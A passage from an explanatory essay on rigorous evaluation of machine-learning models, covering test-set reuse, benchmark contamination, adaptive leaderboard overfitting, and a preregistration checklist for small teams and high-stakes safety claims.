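Fregonara and colleagues also measured how much tuning on the test set inflated each score. The inflation was less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and between 1.0 and 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset in which finetuned models judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The ranking held because every model's score rose by a similar amount. If a team tunes only its finetuned model on the test set, the claimed gain includes all of the inflation, and the researchers acknowledge that such a comparison is unfair.

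They call the inflation small because it is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. But averaging runs reduces that variation without reducing the inflation. On MRPC, averaging 30 runs would cut the variation to about 0.25 points. An error of 1.5 points is tolerable in a claimed gain of 10 points but not in one of 2 points.

The search was also fairly mild, since the researchers chose settings at random and did not use earlier results to decide what to try next. Feldman and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in the worst case, someone who checks k models against n questions with two possible answers can inflate a score by an amount proportional to √(k ÷ n), so using a quarter as many questions doubles the possible inflation. They also show that the inflation is smaller when questions have more possible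 answers, which may partly explain why ImageNet held up so well.

Rankings are less dependable if the models had different training data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts Hardt's defence of rankings, but adds that they are stable only for models trained on the same data. A finetuned model differs from its baseline because it had more training data. Hardt agrees that language models have made rankings less stable. These models learn from huge collections of web pages, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests finetuning all the models on the same task data before comparing them.

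*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covered 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and their answers that were not in the prompt. Giving the models no credit for leaked questions changed their ranking. A team that finetunes such a model starts from a contaminated baseline, even if its own training data are clean.

Benchmarks that report many separate scores have another weakness. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), Allouah and Duchi argue that if a model can be best at one of many things, more submissions set records, and each record reveals something about the hidden test. They built simple programs that sent each question to one of two language models, submitted thousands of random versions, and combined them using the feedback. With feedback on separate tasks, the final program came first on the reused questions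 but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, averaged over four benchmarks, compared with 49% when the feedback was a single overall score. This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and they do not establish how often ordinary development has the same problem.

Hardt's argument is therefore a good reason not to worry too much when choosing between many similar models on a large public benchmark. But a team that publishes how much one model improved on a few hundred questions still needs questions it has not used for tuning.

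### How much effort is worthwhile?

Two people can get much of the protection for about a day's extra work:

1. One of them sets aside the held-out questions and keeps them from the other, who trains the model.
2. They write a one-page plan with two or three targets, including one for an ability that might get worse.
3. They run the baseline and a constant answer on the development questions and test the verdict script on invented scores.
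4. They upload the plan to a public registry before training.
5. They score the final model once and report every target and deviation.

They probably can't also validate a judge with experts, train several models with different seeds, or collect the roughly 2,550 questions needed to show that a loss is smaller than 2 points. They should make a narrower claim instead, for example that this model gained 6 points on these coding questions and that they did not test general medical knowledge thoroughly enough to rule out a loss.

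A high-stakes safety claim needs stronger safeguards because other people could be harmed if it is wrong. If a developer says that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, outsiders should review the plan before testing and keep control of the test questions. The plan should test the ability in several ways and state what the developer will do if the result is unclear. The developer should also disclose every evaluation it started, including those it abandoned. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that test data should count as leaked as soon as someone sends them over the internet to a model. By that standard, a developer that tests through an online service needs new questions for each claim.

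Socart compares the two situations to errands. Someone carrying a solid bottle of olive oil to Plato's house can run, but someone carrying a fragile vase should walk.

Exploration without registration is the better choice when nobody yet knows what to measure, or when a mistake would take only an afternoon to correct. A team that wants to try fifty mixtures of training data shouldn't write a plan for each one. It can choose the best mixture on the development set and save its unused questions for one registered test. If someone discovers dangerous behaviour in a released model by accident, they should report it immediately, label the finding exploratory, and run the registered test later.
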